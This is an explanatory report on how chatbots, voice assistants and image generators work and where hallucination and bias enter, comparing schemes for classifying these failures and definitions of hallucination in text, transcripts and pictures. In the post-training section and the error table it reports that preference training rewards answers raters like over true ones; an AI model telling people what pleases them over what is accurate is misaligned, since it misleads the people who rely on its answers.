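# Bias and hallucination in chatbots, voice assistants and image generators

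## How chatbots, voice assistants and image generators produce their output

A chatbot answers typed messages in text, a voice assistant answers spoken requests aloud, and a text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. All three run on neural networks, programs that learn patterns from large collections of examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They are prone to hallucination, meaning fluent or realistic output that the input or the facts do not support, and to bias, meaning systematic differences in how they serve or portray groups of people. The causes of these faults depend on how each system builds its output.

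### Chatbots

The core of a chatbot is a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, usually with some randomness that favours the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-word answer takes several hundred runs. Common Sense Media's *Generative AI Chatbots*, a risk assessment by a US non-profit, gives the example of "It was a dark and stormy", which an LLM will very likely continue with "night" rather than "algebra".

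The model does not look up facts at any point in this loop. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of the network affect one another, and it produces true and false sentences by the same procedure. Each new token also becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) links this to a mismatch between training and use, which researchers call exposure bias. The model is trained to predict the next word after a flawless text, but in use it continues its own text, so a wrong token early on can lead to more wrong ones.

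That explains how an error grows, but perhaps not why it arises. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that people also speak one word at a time. They attribute errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, whether or not the model writes word by word. Many newer models generate intermediate steps first, which gives them a chance to correct an error before the final answer.

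Developers train a chatbot's model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The model learns grammar, general knowledge and a range of styles from this text, along with the mistakes and habits of the people who wrote it. If they mostly wrote "she" about nurses, "she" becomes the more likely token in sentences about nurses.

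The result, a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In the next stage, post-training, developers train it further on selected examples and on feedback. *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report by the US Government Accountability Office, outlines the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several of the model's outputs, and developers adjust the weights so that its outputs better match those preferences. Much of a chatbot's helpful tone comes from this training. The method rewards answers that raters like, which are not always true. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, developers can reward correct answers directly.

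Web search adds text from outside the model. In the usual method, called retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from the longer prompt. Search can therefore supply a figure from this morning without any change to the model's weights. It can also introduce errors, because the page may be wrong or the model may misstate a correct page. Search is part of the system around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this distinction with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

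### Voice assistants

Voice assistants are older than LLM chatbots. *X-Talk* (2025), a paper on voice system design, describes the conventional assistant as a sequence of three modules for speech recognition, language understanding and speech synthesis. In classic assistants, the language understanding module matched the user's words to one of a fixed set of commands, such as setting a timer, and picked out the details, such as ten minutes. A program then carried out the command and read out a scripted reply or a database entry. Such an assistant could run the wrong command or fail to find one, but it was unlikely to invent an answer.

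One current design keeps the separate modules in sequence and puts an LLM in the middle. Automatic speech recognition turns the user's speech into text, the LLM writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads it aloud. Most practical systems work this way, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), partly because engineers can replace one module without changing the others. But replies are delayed because each module waits for the one before it, and the speaker's tone and pace are lost because the LLM receives only a transcript.

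The recogniser at the front of this chain may itself contain a language model. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three generations of recogniser. The oldest maps sound to letters with no language model. The second includes OpenAI's Whisper, which learned which words tend to follow which from 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings. The newest feeds the sound into a pretrained LLM. Knowledge of likely word sequences helps with unclear speech, but it also lets a recogniser fill a gap with words that nobody spoke. In one of the paper's examples, a speaker said "grow sea monkeys" and Whisper transcribed this as "go and see what happens".

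The other design is the audio LLM, a language model that takes in sound directly, with no separate transcription step. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) covers both models that learn from speech alone and models that join a speech encoder to a text LLM. The encoder is a network that turns speech into lists of numbers, which the LLM can process much as it processes text. These numbers can preserve pitch, intonation and accent, which let the model respond to a worried voice but also carry information about the speaker's gender, age and background, as Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) note in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*. The model can therefore give different answers to the same words spoken in different voices.

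The two designs differ more in some models than in others. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, built chains from Whisper and the same LLMs that sit inside three audio LLMs, so that differences in the answers would reflect how the sound was handled and not the quality of the LLM. When sorting news stories into four topics, the audio LLM Ultravox and its chain had an agreement score of 0.93, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Another audio LLM, Qwen2-Audio, scored only 0.54 with its chain when judging whether a text was positive or negative. Billa also found words of the transcript in the models' internal states, so an audio LLM may in effect produce a hidden transcript. These are small open models, and large commercial ones may behave differently.

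Some products now mix the designs. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes GPT-Live, the system behind ChatGPT's voice mode, in which an audio model listens and speaks at the same time and passes harder work to a separate LLM. At the launch in July 2026, that LLM was GPT-5.5, which also handled web search. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives OpenAI's scores on a test of finding obscure facts on the web. GPT-Live's larger model scored 75.2%, and the earlier single-model voice mode scored 0.7%. Given this gap, the accuracy of a spoken answer may depend on whether the voice model passed the question to the LLM.

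### Image generators

Most image generators use diffusion. In training, developers take pictures with captions, add random static to them step by step, and train a network to estimate the static so that software can remove it. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure static and removes a little at a time until an image remains. The prompt steers every step. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, write the process as two formulas:

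e = f(u; s)
x = g(e, ε)

Here u is the user's prompt and f is a text encoder, which turns the prompt into e, a set of numbers that represents its meaning. The image network g combines e with random noise ε to produce the picture x. When the encoder is an LLM, s is the developer's standing instructions. Earlier generators used simpler encoders and had no s.

The same prompt with different noise gives a different picture, because the prompt leaves almost every detail unspecified. The prompt "a nurse" doesn't specify the nurse's age or sex, or the colour of the walls, so the network fills in these details with what its training pictures make likely. Unlike a chatbot, which can write a page about a nurse without mentioning the nurse's sex, an image generator can hardly avoid indicating it in a realistic picture of a face.

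In many products, a language model now fills in part of this by expanding or changing the user's words before the image network starts, a step called prompt rewriting. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a page of developer documentation, shows a request for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The request left it slightly ambiguous which animal wears the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style is heartwarming. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* lists several versions of its Imagen generator that rewrite prompts by default, and developers get the new wording back only if the original prompt was shorter than 30 words. When a prompt is about people, the added detail can include assumptions about who they are.

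Not every generator fits this outline. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* describes training GPT-4o's image generator on online images and text together, so that the model can use the preceding chat as well as the prompt. Some generators build a picture out of tokens, much as a chatbot builds a sentence.

### One request, three systems

Products increasingly combine the three kinds of system. ChatGPT, for example, answers in text, holds spoken conversations and makes pictures. OpenAI says more than 150 million people use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features each week. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that the company's image models produce more than 3 billion pictures a week, in ChatGPT and in other companies' software.

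Suppose a user wants a short portrait of a nurse on a night shift, and types the request into a chatbot, speaks it to a voice assistant and gives it to an image generator. The table lists the points where something can go wrong, with invented examples.

| System | Step | How an error can enter | How bias can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Pretraining | Old web pages teach the model an outdated drug dose | "She" becomes likelier than "he" after "nurse" |
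| Chatbot | Tuning on human preferences | Raters prefer a vivid portrait to an accurate one | Raters prefer the kind of nurse they expect |
| Chatbot | Web search | A page gives a wrong staffing figure, or the model misstates a right one | The top results all describe similar nurses |
| Chatbot | Writing token by token | An invented hospital leads to an invented ward and colleagues | An early "she" settles the rest of the portrait |
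| Voice assistant, chain | Speech recognition | The transcript has "nerves" for "nurse" | The recogniser makes more mistakes with some accents |
| Voice assistant, chain | Speech synthesis | The voice garbles the name of a drug | The product reads a nurse's lines in a woman's voice by default |
| Voice assistant, audio LLM | Taking in the sound | The model confuses two words and leaves no transcript to check | The speaker's pitch or accent changes the portrait |
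| Image generator | Prompt rewriting | The new prompt adds sunlight to a night shift | "A nurse" becomes "a young woman in blue scrubs" |
| Image generator | Text encoding | The numbers lose track of who is holding the syringe | The numbers for "nurse" lie close to those for "woman" |
| Image generator | Removing noise | The nurse has six fingers | Training pictures of women fill in what the prompt left open |

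Both voice designs contain a language model, as does an image generator with a prompt rewriter, so everything in the chatbot rows applies to them too. The two right-hand columns also require different kinds of evidence. Anyone who heard the request can tell that a transcript with "nerves" in it is wrong. A skew in portraits can be shown only by a count over many requests, because many nurses are women and a single portrait of a woman is neither wrong nor evidence of bias.

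### How errors add up along a chain

*ChipChat* (2025), a paper on a chain-type assistant, warns that mistakes in early components "propagate and amplify" through the later ones. Simple invented numbers show the basic effect. Say that a recogniser gets 95% of requests right, that the LLM answers 90% of the correctly transcribed requests correctly, and that speech synthesis reads out 98% of the answers without a fault. Of 10,000 requests, 9,500 reach the LLM intact, 8,550 get a correct answer and 8,379 come out of the loudspeaker as they should:

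0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.838

So about 16% of requests fail, although the weakest component fails on only 10%.

This calculation assumes that every faulty transcript ruins the answer, but an LLM can often work out what the user meant from context. If it did so for 200 of the 500 faulty transcripts, the final count would rise from 8,379 to 8,575. Word error rate, the usual measure of speech recognition, also counts errors that may not affect the answer. It is the number of wrongly substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words spoken. If each word had an independent 5% chance of error, a ten-word request would be transcribed perfectly only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), but many of the errors would be minor, such as a missing "the".

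Billa's measurements suggest that the LLM often makes up for transcription errors, at least on clean recordings. Replacing a large version of Whisper with one about a sixth of its size, with the same LLM, lowered scores by less than one percentage point on each of five classification tasks and by 2.6 points on open trivia questions. The effect of an error depends on which word is wrong. In a question about a "mountie", the transcript had "Amante", which removed the clue pointing to Canada, and both Ultravox and its matching chain answered New York City instead of Toronto.

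Stereotypes can add up in the same way. For example, given 100 requests for a picture of a nurse that don't mention the nurse's sex, a rewriter might add "woman" to 60. If the image network draws a woman for three quarters of the prompts that don't specify a sex, the result is 60 + 30 = 90 women, a stronger skew than either component has by itself. Rewriting can also reduce the skew. If the rewriter specified a man in half of the prompts and a woman in the other half, and the network followed the prompts, there would be 50 women, whatever the network's own tendency.

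## Ways of classifying the systems and their failures

To sort failures by the step where they enter, someone has to know how a system works inside. Most published classifications rely on things an outsider can see, such as what goes in and comes out, or who gets hurt. Products that combine text, speech and pictures are hard to place in nearly all of them. Three invented cases show why:

- In a chatbot's voice mode, a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child of four. The system hears "fourteen" and reads out a dose that is too high. It mishears people with the parent's accent more often than other people.
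- In a chat about the history of a hospital, a user asks for a picture of its first nurses. The nurses in the picture wear modern scrubs, and all of them are young white women.
- A user uploads a photograph of a man and a woman in scrubs and asks what it shows. The chatbot describes a doctor and a nurse, in that order, and mentions a stethoscope that isn't there.

Each case mixes an error of fact with a possible bias.

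### Input and output

The simplest scheme sorts systems by the form of their input and output. *From Prompts to Context* (Lê, Abel and Laforge, 2026) lists eleven input-output pairs. For example, Whisper turns audio into text, and OpenAI's DALL-E turns text into pictures. The pair indicates what a checker can compare the output with. A transcript should match the recording, and a picture should match the prompt. A chatbot's answer to a factual question must be checked against the outside world, because the question doesn't contain the answer.

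ChatGPT appears in three of the eleven rows: text to text, image to text, and a last row for systems that mix several forms. The photograph case fits the image-to-text row well, and anyone who has the photo can see that there is no stethoscope. The voice case doesn't fit any row well. The audio-to-audio row covers noise reduction and sound effects, while virtual assistants appear under text to audio and in the mixed row, which is broad enough to include almost any product.

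*Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) sorts the tasks of speech generators by two inputs, one that supplies the words and an optional one that supplies a voice, an accent or an emotion. This separates voice cloning from ordinary speech synthesis. But even this finer list has no place for a voice mode, which has to write a reply, because in all of the listed tasks the output's words come from the input, sometimes translated.

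Sorting systems by input and output also leaves out what happens in between. A chain and an audio LLM both take in sound and return sound, but only the chain produces a transcript that could show "fourteen" in place of "four". The picture case would be classified as text to image, but the earlier messages and a prompt rewriter may have shaped the picture more than the user's last sentence did. The input and output types also don't indicate whether a system will work worse for one speaker than for another.

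### How freely the output can vary

*Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems* (Patro, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by "degree of freedom in output", defined as the largest number of values that can vary independently in the output for a given input. In traditional systems this number is fixed, as in a spam filter, or depends on the size of the input, as in a summariser that only copies sentences out of a text. An LLM can write open-ended text, so nobody can state the number in advance. On this scheme, the older command-matching voice assistants belong with the spam filter, and assistants that use an LLM belong with the chatbots.

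Patro and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are more prone to both hallucination and stereotyping, and illustrate this with pairs of outputs. When asked which dataset a nonexistent study used, a search engine finds nothing relevant, while an LLM names a dataset and adds a citation. Hungarian has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a rule-based translator translates a sentence about a doctor as "He/She is a doctor", while a neural one produces "He is a doctor". These are illustrations, not test results, and nearly all of them concern text. The Hungarian example also depends on how the programmer wrote the rules. A translator with a rule that always gave "he" would be just as biased, even though it had no freedom in its output.

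The bigger problem is that the scheme makes failing to answer look harmless. In another example, a shopper asks for "dope kicks under 100 bucks", possibly in a regional accent, and a traditional product search returns nothing or offers football gear. Patro and colleagues classify this as a robustness problem, not a fairness problem. If the search regularly returns nothing for people who talk this way but returns results for others, that is also a bias. A voice assistant that matches commands could be quite biased in this way without ever making anything up.

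All three hard cases involve open-ended systems, so the scheme correctly predicts invented content in each, but it doesn't distinguish between them. It would help to consider how much freedom the task allows as well as how much the system has. Describing a photograph allows fairly little, since the description should stick to what is there. Transcribing speech allows almost none, so Whisper's error with the sea monkeys went well beyond the task. Generating a picture is an open task, so inventing faces is not a fault, and the concern is which people those faces tend to depict.

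### The level at which harm appears

Another approach, set out in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), starts from the harm and distinguishes three levels at which researchers can look for it: the system's capabilities, people's use of it, and its effects on society. In the paper's worked example, misinformation, a capability test can measure how often a system produces false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on who is using the system, for what, and whether the product labels its output. Wider effects, such as a loss of trust in shared media, depend partly on whether fact-checking institutions exist.

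For the voice case, a capability test would count wrong doses. A study of use would examine whether parents act on a dose they have heard once and can't reread, and a study of society might measure whether people call pharmacists less. The same error rate could lead to very different amounts of harm. Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people believed false information more readily as video than as text, a difference that testing the model alone would not reveal. They also note that hedging is easier in text than in a picture. For example, a chatbot could write that it doesn't know who the hospital's first nurses were.

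The levels are less helpful for locating bias. Weidinger and colleagues put a drop in performance across languages under capability, and differences in how well a system works for different users under human use, where they may be an early sign of unequal effects on society. The parent's accent could therefore come up at any of the three levels, and Weidinger and colleagues say the boundaries between them are gradual. The levels also don't identify the faulty component, so a developer who learns that parents get wrong doses still has to find out whether the error comes from the recogniser or the LLM.

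Besides the levels, Weidinger and colleagues use six areas of harm, including misinformation, malicious use, and "representation and toxicity". One sentence about a photograph can fall into two areas, since the invented stethoscope would count as misinformation and the assumption that the woman is the nurse would count as a representation harm.

Shelby and colleagues divide bias more finely, into five types of harm. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) lists their scheme among the notable ones. One type is quality-of-service harm, where a system fails more often for some groups, as with the parent's accent. Another is representational harm, which would cover the all-white nurses if the pattern held over many pictures. A third is allocative harm, where a system withholds information, resources or opportunities from a marginalised group, as the chatbot would if it understood two parents equally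 well but gave one of them worse advice.

### Who is exposed, and whether anyone meant harm

Hutiri and colleagues started with reported incidents instead of the literature. They found 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023 that involved speech generators, and classified the harms in two ways. The first is how a person is exposed: as the subject of the generated speech, by interacting with it, by suffering from it at a distance, or by being excluded from it. The second is whether the people who created or deployed the system intended harm.

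One of the incidents shows why exposure matters. In swatting attacks, anonymous callers used synthetic voices to report bomb threats so that armed police would raid a school or a home. The police interacted with the synthetic voice, while the people in the building were harmed without hearing it. The generator does what its user wants in such cases, so a scheme built from them works well for fraud and impersonation but less well for unintended errors.

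The classification by Hutiri and colleagues is weakest on bias. Under exclusion, they list stereotyping, erasure and homogenisation, but they found no incidents of any of them. They expect cases to appear as speech generators spread, and mention people with speech impediments, for whom a product may not work. The lack of incidents is weak evidence that such harm is rare, because incident databases collect events that someone reported, and slightly worse service over thousands of requests seldom produces a single event to report. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) draws on Reddit posts and chat logs as well as incidents, which may capture more everyday problems, but it doesn't measure how common or severe the risks are.

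In the voice case, the parent interacts with the system and the child suffers. Nobody intended the harm, and the nearest motive on the list is "featurisation", or adding features to an existing product. Hutiri and colleagues assign no intent to AI systems, so responsibility always rests with people or companies. They also suggest extending the scheme to images, and would class false depictions of history as misrepresentation and erasure. The picture of the nurses would count if it leaves out people who were among the real nurses. The modern scrubs would probably fall outside the scheme, since they harm nobody in particular. Unlike the other schemes, this one accounts for the man and woman in the photograph, who are subjects of the description even if they never use the chatbot.

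### Lists of risks

Other classifications are long lists. Hagendorff (2024), in *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, coded 179 documents paragraph by paragraph and found 378 issues in 19 topics. He ranked the topics by how much the literature discusses them. Fairness and bias came first, followed by safety, harmful content and hallucinations. The numbers depend a lot on who does the coding. *Ethical Concerns of Generative AI and Mitigation Strategies* (2025), a similar exercise, lists 130 issues in 17 themes.

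The ranking measures how much attention problems get, which is a poor guide to how common or severe they are. Hagendorff complains that papers repeat one another's warnings without evidence. One of his examples is the common claim that LLMs leak personal information, although the research he cites found them bad at linking such information to the right person.

His topics also reflect what people were studying. The entry on fairness covers LLMs and image generators, while the entry on hallucinations covers only LLMs. His definition of generative AI lists seven conversions, including text to image and image to text, but none starts from speech. A reader who relied on the review would expect biased pictures and false text, but would be less likely to expect the misheard "fourteen" or the wrong uniforms.

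The generative AI profile of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) is written for organisations that build or use these systems. It lists twelve risks, two of which matter here. One is "confabulation", its term for hallucination, which covers confident falsehoods, output that diverges from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts what the system said earlier. This definition includes a wrong dose, an invented stethoscope and a picture that ignores its prompt. A footnote, however, describes falsehood as mainly a problem of text, because users of image, audio and video generators may want invention. That is true of a picture of a dragon, but less true of a picture of the hospital's first nurses, because a user might take the people shown for the real nurses.

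The other entry, "harmful bias and homogenization", combines image generators that show too few women as judges, models that work less well in some languages or dialects, and output that is too uniform. NIST treats bias and uniformity as reinforcing each other, which seems reasonable, but these problems need different tests. An organisation could count the women in its generated pictures and consider the entry dealt with without ever comparing error rates across accents.

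NIST also notes that calling something a harm presumes a baseline, and that the right baseline for differences between groups is often unclear. It therefore highlights examples in which someone ends up worse off than they would be with no AI system. Suppose a voice assistant mishears 10% of requests from one group and 2% from another. If both groups are still better off with the assistant than without it, comparing their situation to having no assistant would not settle whether the difference in error rates is a harm.

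### How unevenly researchers test text, sound and pictures

Any of these schemes can list a failure that nobody has measured. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, collected more than 200 evaluations, published between January 2018 and December 2023, that researchers had applied to generative systems. The great majority covered only text. Four covered audio output and none covered video. Weidinger and colleagues, in an earlier count that ended in October 2023, put the share for text at 75%. Both groups suggest that text dominates because text systems spread first. Rauh and colleagues add that the distribution does not reflect a considered view of where harm is likely.

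The counts may understate the gap, because both reviews classified evaluations by output. A test of how well a chatbot describes photographs counts as a text evaluation because the chatbot's output is text, and a test of transcripts presumably does too. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later reviews record the input as well.

Coverage of bias was narrow too. Rauh and colleagues found 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity, and 23% of them measured links between occupations and two genders. Few looked at age, disability, religion or nationality. Part of the reason is that developers reused older tests. Winogender and WinoBias, two of the best-known test sets, were originally meant to test whether a program can work out whom a pronoun refers to, but developers adopted them as general tests of bias in LLMs. OpenAI's checks on its image generator DALL-E 2 drew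 on the same idea. As a result, much of the early evidence on bias in generated images is about men, women and jobs.

One simple way to fill the gap is to convert speech or pictures into text and apply the text tests. Rauh and colleagues consider this a useful first step, but the conversion loses some of the evidence. A transcript of a sarcastic remark may read as sincere, and a transcript of a cloned voice doesn't show that the voice was cloned. The conversion can also add bias. If captioning software tends to call people on motorcycles men, a count based on its captions will overstate the number of men in the generated pictures. The chatbot in the photograph case would be a risky choice for this conversion.

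The field has changed since 2023, most visibly in video. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) had three AI models judge 32,592 video clips with sound, made by four generators. At least two of the three judged 49% of the clips harmful. That figure comes from a safety benchmark, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. The judges also differed considerably, with individual rates from 38.5% to 58.5%. *Seeking Human Security Consensus* (2026) applies the same categories of values to text, pictures, video and audio. *AssurAI* (2025) tests image and video generators, among others, with datasets built around Korean society, but it ran each video prompt only once. These projects mostly look for unsafe content, so they only partly fill the gap for false or biased output.

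Testing one form of a product may also reveal little about another. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), an audit of deployed systems, found that both modality and access to web search affect a model's output. It criticises benchmarks that report a single accuracy score and test a model in only one way, often through the programming interface, which most users never use. A good score on typed medical questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a model answers the same questions asked aloud.

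## What counts as hallucination and as bias in text, speech and pictures

Before measuring how often a system hallucinates, a tester has to decide what its output should match. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the standard early definition from work on text generation, which describes hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This definition suits summaries and translations, which can be compared with a source, but most questions to a chatbot come without one.

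Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on the reference it is checked against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that contains a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on factual questions might call it correct.

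Liu and colleagues therefore define hallucination relative to three choices: what counts as true for the task, which part of that the model can see, and which source wins if two conflict. Once a tester has made these choices, each claim in an output is true, false or unknown:

output y contains a hallucination if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in y

Here x is the input and T is the function that assigns the truth values. A claim that the reference can't settle is "unknown" and doesn't count as a hallucination. The formula doesn't specify which reference to use, and Liu and colleagues accept that the rule for conflicts can be subjective. The formula is mainly useful because it makes testers state their assumptions.

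### Answers: faithfulness and factuality

A faithfulness error is output that conflicts with or goes beyond the input it was supposed to follow, while a factuality error conflicts with established facts about the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that the agency approved it in 2019. The table adds some variations on this example.

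| The article | The summary | Faithfulness error? | Factuality error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in 2019 | Approved in 2019 | No | No |
| Approved in 2019 | Rejected | Yes | Yes |
| Approved in 2019 | Approved in 2019, and Merck makes the vaccine | Yes | No |
| Approved in 2017 (a mistake) | Approved in 2017 | No | Yes |

The distinction affects how to fix an error. A better source would prevent the wrong date in the last row, but not the false claim that the agency rejected the vaccine.

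Researchers disagree about how to classify true additions, such as the remark about Merck. Work on summaries has usually counted them as hallucinations, although a chatbot user might welcome them. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, also counts true statements that no training example supports, on the grounds that the model's reasoning has failed. Outsiders could hardly apply this definition, because they would have to search the whole training set. Read literally, the survey's formula would also classify a correct conclusion drawn from two training documents as a hallucination if neither supported it alone.

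Researchers also disagree about whether a wrong answer that expresses doubt counts as hallucination. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, exempts cautious answers. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, likewise restrict the term to wrong answers that express no uncertainty. They audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major venues and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

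Kim and colleagues then divide confident errors by asking the same question in other ways. Suppose a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. If any rewording, instruction or sampling setting produces "Fosse", the error is a "semantic illusion", because the model contained the knowledge in some usable form. The name comes from the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which many people answer with "two" although they know that the ark was Noah's. If no variant produces the right answer or an admission of doubt, the error is a "confabulation". In their tests the labels settled after about ten paraphrases. More paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the confabulation rate is an upper bound on the knowledge that a model can't reach.

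This is a good way to diagnose an error but less suited to measuring what users encounter, because the labels apply to questions, not single answers. If the model confidently names Murakami, never gets the answer right and responds "I don't know" to one rewording, the question counts as expressed uncertainty under the formal definition, even though a user who saw only the first answer would have received a confident falsehood.

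### Transcripts: invented words and misheard words

A transcript only has to be faithful to what was said. If a speaker says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a correct transcript repeats the mistake. It is harder to separate words that the recogniser invented from words that it misheard.

*Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024) defines hallucinations as transcriptions that are fluent and coherent but unrelated in meaning to what the speaker said. In one example, a sentence about a Captain Lake who no longer looked like a London dandy became several lines about someone called Annabel. By contrast, transcribing "millimeter roughly" as "miller made her roughly" is a mishearing, because the two sound alike. The paper treats looping as a separate error, as when "indeed ah" became a long string of "ay".

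A definition based on sound can also apply to single words. For *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues had people listen to recordings of company earnings calls and mark any part of a transcript with "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio. The annotators agreed closely (0.87, where 1 is full agreement). Many of the inventions they marked were short, such as "okay" and "thank you". Under this rule, transcribing "four" as "fourteen" is a mishearing, not a hallucination, even if it leads to a dangerous dose. Whisper's transcription of "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens" would probably be a mixture of the two, since "go and see" resembles "grow sea" but "what happens" sounds little like "monkeys".

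It is sometimes unclear whether a transcription error is a hallucination. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample in which "probably i i had asthma" was transcribed as "What about Erasmus?" The human label was "hallucination", although "asthma" and "Erasmus" share several sounds.

Word error rate can't distinguish the two kinds of error, because it counts substituted, inserted and deleted words regardless of cause. Take the ten-word instruction "she should take the white tablet after breakfast every day". If the recogniser writes "wide" for "white", it has misheard one word and the rate is 10%. If it gets every word right but adds "twice" before "after", the rate is also 10%, although nobody said "twice" and the patient might take a double dose.

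Whole collections of recordings show the same problem. Atwany and colleagues measured nearly equal word error rates for one version of Whisper on court speech (18.8%) and medical conversations (19.2%), but it invented content in 15.4% of the court clips and only 4.5% of the medical ones. An LLM judged which clips contained invented content, and it agreed with a human judge somewhat less (0.60) than two humans agreed with each other (0.71). The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the gap is large enough that Whisper probably did invent content more often in the court clips. Barański and colleagues found inventions in transcripts with error rates as low as 6.25%, equivalent to one wrong word in sixteen.

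Frieske and Shi also tested word error rate, by training a recogniser on audiobooks plus some recordings deliberately paired with unrelated sentences. On one set of clear recordings, its word error rate was 6.99%, slightly better than the 7.27% of a recogniser trained without such pairs. These figures alone would have given no reason to suspect the recogniser trained on mismatched pairs.

### Pictures: broken requests and unrequested additions

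Definitions of hallucination in pictures differ in scope. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two categories as for text, faithfulness errors and factuality errors. A picture of pears is a faithfulness error if the prompt asked for peaches. A laser beam that passes through glass without bending is a factuality error, because it breaks the laws of physics. *InfiHall-Bench* (Qiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition that covers only contradictions or omissions of the prompt's explicit requirements.

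Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, call such failures alignment errors and reserve "hallucination" for what the model adds. They distinguish three types:

- Object hallucination is the addition of things that the prompt doesn't mention, such as oranges in "a bowl of apples". If O is the set of requested objects, the picture has an object hallucination when it contains a non-empty set O′ with O′ ∩ O = ∅, meaning that none of the objects in O′ are among those requested.
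- Attribute hallucination is the addition of a property that the prompt doesn't imply. For example, "a doctor" may consistently come out as a man in a white coat.
- Relation hallucination is the addition of a connection that doesn't follow from the prompt. "A man and a dog" may become a man walking a dog on a leash.

A bowl of apples and oranges therefore contains a hallucination under Kasaei and Rohban's definition but not under that of Qiao and colleagues, who would instead count an empty bowl as a hallucination. Rates measured under the two definitions can't be compared.

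Kasaei and Rohban's case for their definition is short, and can be set out as follows:

1. In language models, hallucination means content that comes from the model's prior knowledge or biases instead of from the input.
2. Image generators add objects, attributes and relations that the prompt doesn't contain.
3. These additions follow patterns. "A wedding cake", for instance, may always produce a tall, tiered, white cake.
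4. The prompt doesn't explain the patterns, so they come from associations that the model has overlearned, which are a form of bias.
5. The additions are therefore hallucinations, and tests that only look for the requested elements miss them.

The second premise is clearly true. For the third, Kasaei and Rohban give examples but no counts, although audits have found such patterns in generated pictures of people. The fourth needs qualifying, because developers also ask for additions. Park and colleagues reproduce the default instructions of the generator Qwen-Image, which call for details of colour, shape, size, texture and quantity. The choice of a white cake may reflect a learned association, but the decision to specify a colour was partly the developer's. This use of "bias" is also very broad, since it would include tendencies that are unfair to no one, such as putting horses on grass.

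A more serious objection is that no prompt specifies everything in a picture, so some additions are unavoidable. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) gives the example of "a monkey cutting a cake", which implies a cutting tool. "A man counting money in a car" doesn't specify the currency or which side the steering wheel is on, but a realistic picture may have to show both.

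Kasaei and Rohban exempt attributes that the prompt implies and relations that it entails, but they don't exempt implied objects, so the monkey's knife would count as a hallucination. If they did, the knife would no longer count, but the position of the steering wheel still would, because the prompt implies neither left nor right. When the definition is applied strictly, practically every realistic picture contains a hallucination, so the definition can't be used to rank generators.

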